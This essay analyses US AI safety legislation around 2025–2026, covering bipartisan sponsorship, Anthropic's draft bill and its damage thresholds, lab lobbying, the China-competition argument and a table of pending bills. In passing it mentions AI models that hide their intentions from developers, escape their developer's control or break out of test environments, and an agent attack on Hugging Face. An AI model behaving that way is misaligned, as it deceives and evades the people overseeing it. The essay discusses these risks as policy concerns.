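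The bill had two Republican sponsors, two Democrats and an independent, and its title appealed to people worried about China. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, on ARI's website, presented the bill as a safeguard against misalignment as well as misuse, while the senators' own announcement concentrated on misuse. Supporters who feared AGI could hope the proposed office would eventually look at loss of control too, but a sceptical sponsor could reasonably say he had never agreed to that. Congress did not pass the bill, and Romney left the Senate a few weeks later.

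The remedies for these dangers differ as well. A company could comply with much of a law on biological weapons by training its model to refuse dangerous questions and filtering its answers. Neither measure would do much about a model that hides its intentions from its developers. A senator could vote for the law, feel that Congress had dealt with AI risk, and have less patience for the next warning.

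Some draft bills still cover loss of control but set a very high threshold for government action. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

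The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met this standard. It alarmed both parties, but there is no sign that the agents came close to killing 50 people or doing $1 billion in damage. An official who sees the attack as an early warning of something worse would want the government to be able to act before a disaster was imminent. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a July draft, used the same thresholds for a catastrophic risk but required the risk to be "material" rather than imminent.

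A high threshold stops officials from blocking a product because of a vague fear or a political grudge, which is an understandable concern given the administration's dispute with Anthropic. But several AI safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised revisions.

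Anthropic's warnings had been much broader than its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put older proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. He said the ideas in Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. This is a fair explanation for an unfinished draft. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that companies circulate a bill to show what they are asking for, and that offering this one as late as September was a bad sign.

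### Companies on both sides of the aisle

Having sponsors from both parties makes it less likely that a single donor bought the warning, but offers much less protection against a company that lobbies both parties. Gold reported that AI labs and advocacy groups were sending congressional staff comments on the Klobuchar draft before the public had seen it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it.

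Anthropic may have delayed the agreement. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a Punchbowl report, whose sources said that disagreements with the company had put the deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose more about their systems' risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. If the report is right, the dispute doesn't fit the theory that the senators were simply carrying out the labs' wishes, but it does suggest that one lab had a great deal of influence over the details.

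The senators could have published the companies' comments next to the draft. Readers could then have seen which clauses changed at a lab's request, and the sponsors could have pointed to the requests they had refused.

Citing competition with China creates a different problem, because companies that want fewer rules make the same argument. In the spring of 2025, supporters of a ban on state AI laws said a patchwork of rules would make it harder for American firms to compete with China. Cruz raised the idea at a hearing, and Sam Altman told him OpenAI could hardly comply with 50 sets of regulation, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Opponents called the ban a gift to the industry.

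The dispute came up at the China committee's hearing too. Beall thought thousands of state bills would slow the country down, but wanted federal guardrails with any federal override. Clark said states should keep the option to act as long as there was no federal law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that Amodei, from Clark's company, had called a ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt". Less than a week after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a tax bill. The appeal to China evidently doesn't always persuade politicians, even those who want to beat China.

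Invoking competition with China remains a risky way to introduce an AGI warning. An official who says that China must not get AGI first gives opponents a reason to remove anything that slows an American lab, including safety tests. Krishnamoorthi reduced this risk by demanding that American AI meet the same standard as Chinese AI. An official who omits that demand may persuade more colleagues, but to race China rather than to guard against the dangers of AGI.

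### Three bills and one Republican

By 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, Transformer, 2026). None was law. The count leaves out the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the unfinished Senate talks.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
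| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Rely on independent evaluators, with no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Require approval before release | Introduced, not law |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal testing programme | Sponsors asked for a vote, September 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk bill | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Give developers a duty to prevent catastrophes | No agreement by late September 2026 |

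All three bills in Transformer's count would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, and its only Republican sponsor was Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte had co-led the original FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined the revised version, though Lori Trahan said they were still talking.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act supported the same bill but did not give quite the same warning. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs spoke of models that "break out of test environments", and Don Beyer cited a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy, a Republican, said that companies should "show they've done their homework" and that the bill left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. She may be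 just as worried as the two Democrats, but someone who mainly cared about product testing and states' rights could have made the same statement. Her support is therefore better evidence that a Republican can accept strict rules than that she accepts the case about AGI.

The bill is the broadest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is close to the red line that Beall described and Moran accepted in 2025. An official could also base a warning on automated research, because it is specific enough to measure and, unlike biological weapons, central to the argument about AGI.

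Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they want to act on AI. But the bill's sponsors will still need far more than one Republican, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto anything that passes. The bipartisan caucus on AI safety legislation that Wheatley (2026) reported in November, in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, is an obvious place to look for them.
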